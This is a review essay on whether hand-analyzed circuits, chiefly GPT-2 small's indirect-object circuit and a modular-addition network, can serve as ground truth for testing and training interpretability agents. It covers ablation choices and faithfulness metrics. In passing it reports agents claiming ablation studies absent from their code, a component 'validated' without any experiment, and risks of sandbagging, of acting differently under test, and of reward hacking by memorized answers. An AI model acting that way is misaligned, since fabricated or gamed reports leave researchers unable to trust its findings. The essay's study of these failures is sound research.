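# Hand-analyzed mechanisms as ground truth and training signal for automated interpretability

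## Interpretability agents and why they need problems with known answers

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but nobody chooses how the trained network adds two numbers or picks the right pronoun. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand of how they do it. Researchers have narrowed this gap for a handful of behaviors through long manual work. They pick something the network does, experiment on the network's parts, and write down which parts produce the behavior and how. An explanation that people work out and test this way is a *hand analysis*.

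AI systems now do some interpretability research. An *interpretability agent* is a language model connected to software tools that let it run experiments on another network, use each result to choose the next experiment, and finally write an explanation. The explanation may be wrong, and the people who receive it may have no quick way to tell. One proposal is to give agents problems that people have already solved, and use the human answers to test the agents and perhaps to train them. The answer used to score an explanation is called the *ground truth*.

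### Heads, layers and circuits

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing two kinds of *component*, a part that researchers can study separately. An *attention head* moves information between positions in the text. Some of its weights determine which tokens it draws on, and others determine what it copies from them. An *MLP layer* (for "multilayer perceptron", a small network of units called neurons) processes each position separately. Both kinds add their output to a running total at that position, the *residual stream*, which supplies the input to all later components. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

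Because every output stays in the stream, the number of possible connections grows quickly. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers favor because it is small, has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers across its 12 layers. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports roughly 32,000 connections among them. A *circuit* is the set of components and connections that carries out one behavior.

Researchers learn what a component contributes by interfering with it. *Ablation* replaces its output with something else, such as zeros or its average over many inputs, to see what changes. *Activation patching* is a more targeted form of ablation that uses the component's output on a second, contrasting input as the replacement.

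GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". A researcher writes a second sentence in which John gives the drink, so that the right completion is "Mary", then runs the model on it and stores the output of every head. Next, she runs the model on the original sentence, replacing one head's output with the stored value and letting everything else compute as usual. If the model's preference for "John" shrinks, that head carries information about who gave the drink, since nothing else differs between the two sentences. If the preference doesn't change, the head probably plays no part, although other heads sometimes make up for a missing one, which is called self-repair.

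Patching everything outside a proposed circuit at once tests the circuit as a whole. Khadka feeds in the original sentence, overwrites every connection outside the circuit with its value from the contrasting run, and measures how far the next-token probabilities move. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they part. *Faithfulness* is then

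*f* = 1 − *D* / *D*₀

where *D* is the divergence with only the circuit intact and *D*₀ the divergence with every connection cut. An exact match with the full model scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. If cutting everything gives a divergence of 2 and the circuit leaves 0.1, faithfulness is 0.95. The whole network trivially scores 1, so the number means something only for a small circuit. It also depends on the replacement values. Gao, in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, prefers averages over all the text a model trained on to averages over sentences from the task, which makes a slightly stronger test, because task averages leave in place whatever the task's sentences have in common.

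### Which steps software and agents already do

Researchers studying a circuit usually start with *localization*, finding the components that take part. They then assign each component a role, which is called *circuit explanation*, and validate the explanation by checking whether it predicts the results of new ablations and patches. These stages overlap in practice, because researchers look for a new explanation when a test fails.

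Localization is largely automated. A person still picks the behavior, writes prompts that bring it out, and chooses a measure of how strongly the model shows it. ACDC, a 2023 program, then removes connections, checking after each removal that the measure stays about the same. Later methods estimate the importance of every connection in a few passes through the network.

Explanation has stayed manual for longer. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) still call it largely manual and hard to scale, and they built an agent, HyVE, to do it. Given a circuit that someone has already located, HyVE takes one component at a time. It inspects the component's activity, proposes a role, and writes and runs code for an intervention that could refute the proposal. If the proposal is refuted, HyVE adds the failed claim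 to its notes and tries again. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave a similar job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component. The agents in *Circuit Oracle*, a 2026 conference paper, work from attribution graphs, maps of the internal influences behind a particular output, and need no special training.

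Validation is the weak step. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger language models usually proposed roles that fitted what they had observed, but then wrote incomplete test plans, produced code that failed to run, and left hypotheses unresolved. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about an agent that reviews other agents' research, described more serious failures. Some agents claimed to have run ablation studies that were not in their code. One "validated" a component by checking that its name was on the list of inputs, without running an experiment. Newer models may well write better code, but false claims about what the code did are a different kind of failure, which readers can catch only by reading the code. Tan concluded that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they report.

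### The argument for hand analyses

The case for hand analyses answers that problem of trust. It has five premises:

1. Agents will do most interpretability research.
2. An agent can write a fluent explanation that is wrong.
3. Only problems with known answers show how often that happens.
4. Training an agent takes a signal that separates right explanations from wrong ones.
5. Hand analyses that have survived testing can supply both the problems and the signal.

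Researchers have each made parts of this argument. In MIT's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (2024), Schwettmann, who helped create the FIND benchmark, said that clean benchmarks with ground-truth answers had driven much of the progress in language models, and hoped that FIND would do the same for interpretability. Haklay and colleagues describe replication of published work as a common way to evaluate research agents, and they scored their own agent against six published circuit analyses. The clearest example of using known answers for training is *Can an LLM Learn to Investigate Another LLM?*, which describes an experiment that rewards a small language model for naming the heads in published circuits, or a head planted for the purpose. FIND and the 84 test circuits of Khan and colleagues have known answers because researchers built them in. Much of the published support is therefore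 for known answers in general, and less of it is for answers that people found by analyzing a naturally trained network.

The claim that agents will do most interpretability work is a forecast. *Prospects for alignment automation* gives a 66% interval of 2027 to 2030 for the automation of interpretability, assuming that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles every 100 to 250 days. The argument for problems with known answers doesn't require agents to do most of the work. It applies as soon as people act on agents' reports without redoing the experiments.

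Tan's cases show that a fluent explanation can be wrong. In an older example from neuroscience, researchers applied their field's standard methods to a computer chip whose design is fully documented, and got plausible explanations that had nothing to do with how the chip operates. They could tell the explanations were wrong because they had the design.

Researchers disagree about whether known answers are the only way to validate interpretability methods. *InterpBench* (2024) gives the argument that they are. Before trusting a general procedure that checks circuits without human answers, one has to see it tell true circuits from false ones, which requires cases where the truth is already known. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a different ground truth, based on whether an explanation lets an expert catch the model's mistake and whether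 a repair based on it works. His example is a doctor who questions a diagnosis and needs to see which assumption produced it. On this view, a published circuit is irrelevant. But a repair can succeed even if the explanation behind it is false, since changing a component may remove a symptom for some other reason. Barez's test is therefore better for someone who wants a working repair, but not for someone who wants to know whether the explanation is true, who should compare it with a known mechanism. Many researchers want the repair. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, for example, has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now measures its progress on proxy tasks.

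Interpretability agents need a training signal, but it may not have to come from a known mechanism. *Scalable end-to-end interpretability* proposes training assistants to predict the results of interventions, or to find neurons whose ablation switches a behavior on or off. Running the network provides the correct answers, in any quantity and without human labor. This training rewards correct predictions, which an assistant could make without being able to explain them, so the proposal also forces the assistant's knowledge through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. *Prospects for alignment automation* also predicts that progress will come from training against downstream measures.

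The most doubtful premise is that there are enough trustworthy hand analyses. *InterpBench* calls human-curated circuits "expensive and possibly unreliable". In *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the largest model that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and a substantial effort to understand one with 432 parameters has failed. GPT-2 small has more than 100 million. ARC's standard is strict, however, because it requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the model's accuracy, derived from the model's structure, that is competitive with one obtained by sampling inputs. A hand analysis can fall far short of that standard and still make a usable answer key, though how far short depends on the use.

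### Testing, calibrating and training

Evaluating agents on known mechanisms can mean ranking them, judging how far to believe a particular report, or rewarding them in training, and each use places different requirements on the examples.

A *test* compares one agent with another, or with last year's version, and needs dozens of independent circuits. If an agent explains 80% of circuits correctly, its score has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 16 percentage points on a test of six circuits and about 4 on a test of 84. With six, a mediocre agent can easily outscore a good one. The answers also have to be new to the agent. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads of the indirect-object circuit, the field's most famous hand analysis, from memory, and Khan and colleagues left that circuit out of their benchmark for this reason. Mistakes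 in the answer key matter less than one might expect, because they lower every agent's score by about the same amount. The ranking survives unless some agent makes the same mistakes as the key, for example because it has read the same papers.

*Calibration* means working out how much to trust an agent's report on a network that nobody has analyzed. This requires an error rate rather than a ranking, and showing that an error rate is low takes many examples. An agent that makes no mistakes on *n* problems has, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 3/*n*, so a claim of "under 1%" takes about 300 problems without a mistake. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, the agent's true error rate can be up to five percentage points above or below the measured one, however many problems are added. The examples must also resemble the networks on which people will rely on the agent, because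 a rate measured on toy circuits may not carry over to a large model. The agent also has to be unable to tell the test from real work, since it might take more care over a test. Tan suggests interpretability as a good setting for studying research sabotage and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

*Training* needs the most examples. One circuit can be used for many attempts with varied prompts, but an agent that keeps seeing the same few circuits may learn those circuits instead of a method. Few worked-out mechanisms are available. Khadka's twelve training behaviors, for example, are four variants each of three mechanisms that people had already worked out. Khadka based the reward on faithfulness and circuit size, and used the human analyses only to check the results afterwards. When the human answers do supply the reward, they can be public in principle, but an agent that remembers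 them can earn the reward without running any experiments. Examples used this way can also no longer serve as tests.

Known answers need to be most accurate when they are used for training. Scattered errors mostly slow learning down, but an agent will learn to repeat a consistent error. Gao points out that the indirect-object analysis, which covers two dozen heads, does not attempt to explain the MLP layers. An agent rewarded for matching analyses like that one would learn to leave the MLP layers out. Lenient grading does similar damage. Khan and colleagues used two language models as judges and kept the lower of the two scores, because they consider credit for a false claim more harmful than too little credit for an incomplete one. Lenient judging inflates test scores, and in training the agent will also learn which errors the judge accepts and produce more of them. *Can an LLM Learn to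 Investigate Another LLM?* uses no language-model judges in its reward, which is possible when the answer is a list of heads but much harder when it is a paragraph about what they do.

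## A language-model circuit analyzed by hand, and how well it has held up

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has been re-tested more than most hand-analyzed circuits, so it is a good case for judging whether such analyses can serve as ground truth. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Other researchers now use their circuit as a standard. Khadka, for example, argues that a circuit found by a trained agent captures the real mechanism if it contains the published components, because people found those components without the agent's reward. This argument holds only if the published components are correct.

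### Tracing the answer backward

Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. They measured how strongly the model prefers "Mary" with the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The model ranked the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences.

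This procedure solves the task: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry it out. They found the heads by starting at the output and working backward with a method they call *path patching*. Ordinary activation patching shows that a head matters, but not whether it writes the answer itself or influences a later head that does. To separate these cases, the researchers take a head's output from a run on a sentence with three unrelated names and no right answer, and put it into the run on the original sentence. They hold all other heads at their original outputs, so that the change reaches only one destination, such as the final scores or the inputs of some later heads. If the logit difference drops, the head matters by that route. Each newly found group of heads becomes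 the destination in the next round.

### What the heads do

The table lists the 26 heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the sentence, John.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
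| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Raise the right name's score when the name movers are missing |

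Only a few heads in the last layers affect the output directly. Three of them, the name movers, raise the score of the right name. At the end of the sentence they give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average, and the more attention they give a name, the more they raise its score (the correlation is above 0.81). To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the model's internal vector for a name through the weights that determine what the head copies, and looked at which tokens scored highest. The same name was in the top five more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the scores of the names they attend to. The researchers speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

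Name movers can copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so other heads must direct their attention. A head's attention depends on how a vector at its own position, the *query*, compares with vectors at earlier positions. The researchers found the four S-inhibition heads by path patching into the name movers' queries. When they patched all four at once, the name movers gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

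The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", and they pass on two signals: which name occurs twice, and where it first occurred. To separate the signals, the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the first two names had swapped places, the repeated name was still John but its first position was different, and the logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favored "John". When the sentence had unrelated names in the same positions, the logit difference fell only to 2.45. The six combinations they tried roughly fit the formula

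logit difference ≈ 2.31 *p* + 0.99 *t*

where *p* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and *t* is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. Position therefore counts more than twice as much as the name.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so information about the first one must already be there. Earlier heads bring it by two routes. The duplicate token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". They find "went" by matching the second "John" with information about the first that the previous token heads have already copied onto "went".

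Evidence from outside the indirect-object sentences also supports these roles. The researchers gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to an earlier copy of the current token. The other heads in these groups have messier attention, and 0.10 did not stand out in this test. To check that the position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads, the researchers patched in those heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop.

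The researchers found the backup name movers while checking for missing heads. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They kept the eight of these heads with the largest effect, using a cutoff they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave like ordinary name movers. The other four attend to other names as well or instead, and one, head 9.7, attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score.

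### Three tests of the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues then tested the 26 heads together by ablating every head outside the circuit, replacing its output with its average over the three-name sentences. They measured faithfulness as |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|, the gap between the full model's average logit difference and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But the gap was only 0.1 for a circuit of 13 heads that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three messier heads, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to include the other 13.

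The *completeness* test looks for missing parts. If a model has two separate circuits for a task and either one is enough, a researcher who finds only one will still measure perfect faithfulness. Removing the known circuit exposes the mistake, because the researcher's version of the model fails while the real model still performs the task. So for any set of heads *K* inside the circuit, the gap |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so the researchers could only sample them. The gap was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But a greedy search, which added heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mix heads from different groups, and the researchers could not explain why they produce large gaps.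 The 13-head circuit did about as badly in the greedy search, and worse than the 26-head circuit on random sets and whole groups.

The *minimality* test checks whether each head is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. Every head passed, but the threshold was low, and some heads contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. Heads 9.0 and 11.9, for instance, changed the logit difference by 0.04, and only after the researchers removed all the name movers and negative heads.

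The explanation also led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John an extra time instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra text alone was not the cause. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their explanation does not cover.

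### How the score depends on the ablation

A circuit can score badly because it is wrong or because the test is flawed. In 2024 another group repeated the faithfulness measurement on the indirect-object circuit and two others, using different ablation methods. They found that the 87% faithfulness score depends heavily on seemingly minor choices in how the ablation is done.

One choice is whether to ablate only whole heads or individual connections too. Removing the heads outside the circuit keeps every connection between the heads inside it, including some that play no part in the explanation, such as those running directly from the previous token heads to the name movers. When the 2024 group ablated those connections as well, the circuit produced close to 150% of the model's logit difference, so its output favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model's does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*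 (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect on circuits that an automatic method had found in five other language models. Keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The score also depends on how it is averaged. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average. One can instead take the ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, dividing the averages gives 80% and averaging the ratios gives 125%. On the real prompts, some ratios were above 10,000% and few were close to 100%. The 87% score also depended on computing the replacement averages over very few sentences. The 2024 group reproduced it with about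 four sentences and got higher scores with larger samples.

The circuit also scored higher on sentences that name the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave") than on sentences that name the giver second. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2, whether the method searched on giver-first sentences, giver-second sentences, a mixture, or passive sentences. A circuit's score can therefore depend more on the test sentences than on how the circuit was found.

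The replacement values determine what a circuit must do to pass the test. Zeros remove everything a component contributes, so the circuit has to produce the whole behavior, including the prediction that a name should come next. Averages over similar sentences preserve that prediction, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. The 2024 group concluded that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit until someone specifies the ablation. They found a clear example in tiny transformers compiled from written programs, where every part was known. Earlier work had defined the correct circuits for these models using zeros but searched for them using values from other inputs, and the search methods had looked weak. When the group used the same kind of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly, which showed that the mismatch had caused the earlier poor results.

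### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing one ablation and using it to compare circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked how often the worse of two circuits then gets the higher score. Their score is

*F*(*S*) = −E[*D*(*M*(*x*) ‖ *S*(*x*))]

where *M*(*x*) and *S*(*x*) are the next-token probabilities that the model and the circuit *S* give for prompt *x*, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and E is the average over 100 validation prompts. A perfect circuit scores zero and all others score below zero. To decide which circuit is better, they use a second measure, *Q*, the percentage of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model over 100 new prompts. It counts agreement on the model's mistakes too. To compute *Q*, they always replace signals outside the circuit with signals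 from other prompts, which they call *resampling*, even when *F* uses zeros or averages.

*F* misranks a pair of circuits when *Q*(*B*) > *Q*(*W*) but *F*(*W*) > *F*(*B*), where *B* is the better circuit and *W* the worse. Both circuits in a pair have the same size, because larger circuits usually preserve more behavior. The two measures could disagree for a harmless reason, since *F* depends on all the probabilities and *Q* only on the final answer. The experiment shows how often they disagree, and how much *Q* a researcher loses by using *F* to choose between circuits.

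Geng and colleagues made the first set of candidates by editing the circuits from four hand analyses, replacing from one component to 75% of the components in each circuit with others from outside it. The four are the indirect-object circuit, Greater-Than (GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year), Docstring (a four-layer model with no MLP layers fills in the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation), and Acronym (GPT-2 small predicts the letters of an acronym). For Greater-Than, *Q* is the percentage of valid answers instead of agreement with the model. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs among the edited circuits.

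| Replacement used for *F* | Indirect object | Greater-Than | Docstring | Acronym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 6.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Averages | 24.7 | 6.2 | 12.7 | 20.2 |
| Zeros | 19.5 | 53.4 | 18.6 | 33.8 |

On Greater-Than, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% with resampled values to 53.4% with zeros, which is about chance. In those misranked pairs, the worse circuit scored on average 25.5 percentage points lower on *Q*. On the indirect-object task, averages were the bigger problem. In comparisons between the hand-made circuit and an edited version, the misranking rate was 4.4% with resampling and 33.9% with averages.

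Edited circuits are artificial, so the researchers repeated the comparison on circuits that four automatic methods had found for the same tasks. With resampling, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. The rates were lower, between 2.5% and 16.2%, on ten models from InterpBench, each built with a known mechanism. Replacing *F* with a score based on logit differences or probabilities changed the results little.

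Many of these errors are small. With resampling, the worse of two discovered circuits was on average only one or two points behind on *Q*. On most of the four tasks, *Q* comes from 300 answers (three sets of replacement values for each of 100 prompts), so one answer changes it by a third of a point. Some of the misranked pairs may therefore be ties that the sample was too small to show. Among the edited circuits from the hand analyses, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs under resampling differed by at least five points. Sampling error cannot explain the results with zeros, where the median difference was 14 points. Faithfulness with resampling separates good circuits from bad ones reasonably well, but is unreliable for choosing between two good ones.

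Geng and colleagues attribute such misrankings to what they call *context distortion*. The components inside a circuit still take input from components outside it, and ablation changes that input. One circuit can score higher than another because the altered input disrupts it less. To test this, they selected 100 pairs whose misranking persisted on new prompts and whose *Q* differed by at least half a point. For each pair, they restored the model's real signals on some of the excluded connections and checked whether the ranking changed. In 96 of the 100 cases, they found a set of connections that reversed the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, so this result shows that a suitable set nearly always exists, not that an arbitrary one would work. Restoration can't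 replace the score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed itself.

The experiment also cannot show which circuit the model actually uses. *Q* comes from an ablated model, and the researchers acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers through a different mechanism. These results weaken the case for the measuring tool but leave the case for the indirect-object circuit roughly unchanged.

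### Error bars

A faithfulness score is an average over a sample, and researchers often check it repeatedly while an experiment runs, stopping when the result looks good. This makes scores look more certain than they are. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes reporting a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that stays valid however often one checks and whenever one stops. For a fixed number of samples *n*, a simple bound already gives the cost. To know a score between 0 and 1 to within ±*ε* with probability 1 − *δ*, one needs

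*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

which is 738 samples for ±0.05 at 95% confidence. Confidence sequences that take account of how much the results vary are much cheaper when they vary little.

Asiaee applied the method to indirect-object circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the behavior restored by copying the heads' outputs from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt. All the circuits scored between 95.9% and 97.2%. For the 13-head circuit, 102 samples were enough to establish a score of at least 90%, and 357 were enough for at least 95%. The circuit of three name movers needed 110 samples for the 90% claim.

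That last result shows how little the guarantee covers. The name movers' outputs already contain the answer that the earlier heads helped to work out, so copying them restores the behavior without showing how the model produced it. A circuit with no duplicate token, induction or S-inhibition heads gets nearly the same certified score as one with more than four times as many heads. Asiaee makes the general point that the method solves estimation but not identification, so narrow error bars on a score do not show that it measures the right thing.

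Bayat Makou and colleagues, reviewing earlier tests of the circuits themselves, write that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency (the circuit alone produces the behavior) and necessity (the behavior disappears without it).

### Whether there is one circuit to find

Scoring an explanation against a reference circuit assumes the behavior has only one circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this assumption with a simple copying task, in which a model sees a sequence like "A B C D ... A B C" and must produce "D". They ran ACDC, the program that removes connections one by one, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they drew tokens from four frequency ranges, rare to common, and from a mixed sample, and ran the search three times per condition.

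The 75 resulting circuits had different connections, but the researchers concluded that this was because ACDC returns one of many interchangeable circuits each time, not because the models handle rare and common words by different mechanisms. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and vice versa. Repeated searches in the same condition also returned different circuits. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their tests, the researchers trained small transformers that do use two mechanisms, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed very small effects, and they do not cover differences between token positions.

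Comparing lists of components can also mislead. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in simple proofs, then compared the circuits in an ordinary version of a model and a version with 75% of its weights set to zero. They took the ten most important heads from each and divided the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads across both lists. The overlap was high, at 0.666, but many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028. An agent's list of heads can match a published list because of similar flaws in the comparison. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers always state how they break ties and what overlap they would expect by chance.

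For the indirect-object task, the existence of many equivalent circuits is more of a problem for the list of heads and connections than for the heads' roles, because circuits with different connections can still carry out the same steps. An agent that finds an unpublished connection from a duplicate token head to an S-inhibition head may well be right, but one that says the name movers detect repeated names is wrong under any of the equivalent circuits.

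### Doubts about the circuit itself

Some doubts remain whichever ablation one uses. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running when they tested the circuit. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the layers that the analysis leaves out also contribute to the model's performance on the task. The researchers do not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or how the induction heads' output becomes a position signal. They also skipped some checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

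uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for prompts on which a circuit departs most from the model. They paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement values for each of three circuits and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence for all million pairs. The indirect-object circuit did worst, with an average of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. Greater-Than averaged 2.09 with a maximum of 5.31, and even in its ten worst cases the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

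The indirect-object failures often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences but contribute in romantic ones. This pattern in the prompts' meaning is hard to explain as an artifact of the measurement method, so it is evidence against the circuit, though the test sentences contained only eight different objects. The Docstring failures are more ambiguous. Seven of the ten worst cases used the same source of replacement values, which pushed the circuit toward "file", a parameter name that was not in the prompt. The circuit may be missing components, or that source may be unusually disruptive.

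The averages also cover more than the original analysis tried to explain, which was only the choice between two names. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compared the probabilities of every possible next token, and they took replacement values from sentences with different objects and places. On the choice between names, Geng and colleagues found that the circuit agreed with the model on 99% of new prompts, even though they ablated individual connections. The particular connections matter too. Average agreement fell to 95% when they replaced 5% of the connections with others, to 66% when they replaced 20%, and to 53% when they replaced half, which is close to guessing. The Docstring circuit agreed with its model on only 34% of prompts in the same test, and circuits from three of the automatic methods did slightly better on average. A circuit is not a reliable answer key just because it was published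 as a hand analysis.

The indirect-object circuit is good enough to serve as ground truth for some questions. Several independent experiments support the roles of the name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous token heads, and of the clearer duplicate token and induction heads, so an agent that contradicts those roles is very probably wrong. The circuit's exact membership is much less certain. A grader should not penalize an agent for adding MLP layers or for leaving out the backup heads, which the researchers chose with an arbitrary cutoff. The circuit also can't serve as a test for an agent that remembers it, and Haklay and colleagues found that GPT-5, too, could describe its main groups of heads from memory.

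## Small algorithmic models explained in full or nearly so

GPT-2 small uses the same components for many tasks, so it is hard to say where the indirect-object circuit ends. Several research groups have instead tried to explain whole networks, each trained from scratch on one mathematical task and small enough to test on every possible input. These hand analyses are the most likely to be complete. They are far more precise than the analysis of the indirect-object circuit, but researchers have revised several of them and have disagreed about what one set of networks computes.

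### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, counting starts again from zero when a sum reaches the modulus *p*, as on a clock face, so 8 + 6 = 2 when *p* is 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network memorized the training pairs early on but began to get the test pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This late jump, called *grokking*, suggests that the network replaced memorized answers with a general method, and Nanda and colleagues worked out that method.

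The network places the numbers around a circle. For a given frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. The embedding table, which turns each input into a vector, stores the cosine and sine of this angle. The attention and MLP layers then add the angles of the two inputs, using the identity

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and the matching identity for sines. The last step scores every possible answer *c*:

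score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

where the sum runs over a few frequencies *k*, each with its own weight in the real network. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score.

A small case shows why the network uses several frequencies. If *p* = 5, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the right answer is 2.

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
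| Score from *k* = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score from *k* = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but the neighboring answers on the circle score fairly close to it. Adding the other frequency widens the gap from 0.69 to 2.5, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer. The gap matters more with *p* = 113, where any single frequency gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998 and the right one a score of 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

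The formula predicts the network's actual scores, which is much stronger evidence for this explanation than a list of important components would be. It accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, of which there are 113 for each of the 12,769 pairs. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss on test pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part the formula misses seems to be noise that slightly hurts the network.

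The researchers found the same pattern inside the network. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula in a single frequency, and substituting the formula for all 433 raised the loss by only 3%. Ten directions in the MLP layer's output, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, encode the answer. Removing only those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing.

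Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to track how the circular method formed during training, which the accuracy curve did not show. They took saved copies of the network from earlier in training and measured how well each performed with only the five frequencies, and how much performance each lost without them. The method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was largely in place by 9,400, before the test accuracy jumped. The jump came when the network lost its memorized answers.

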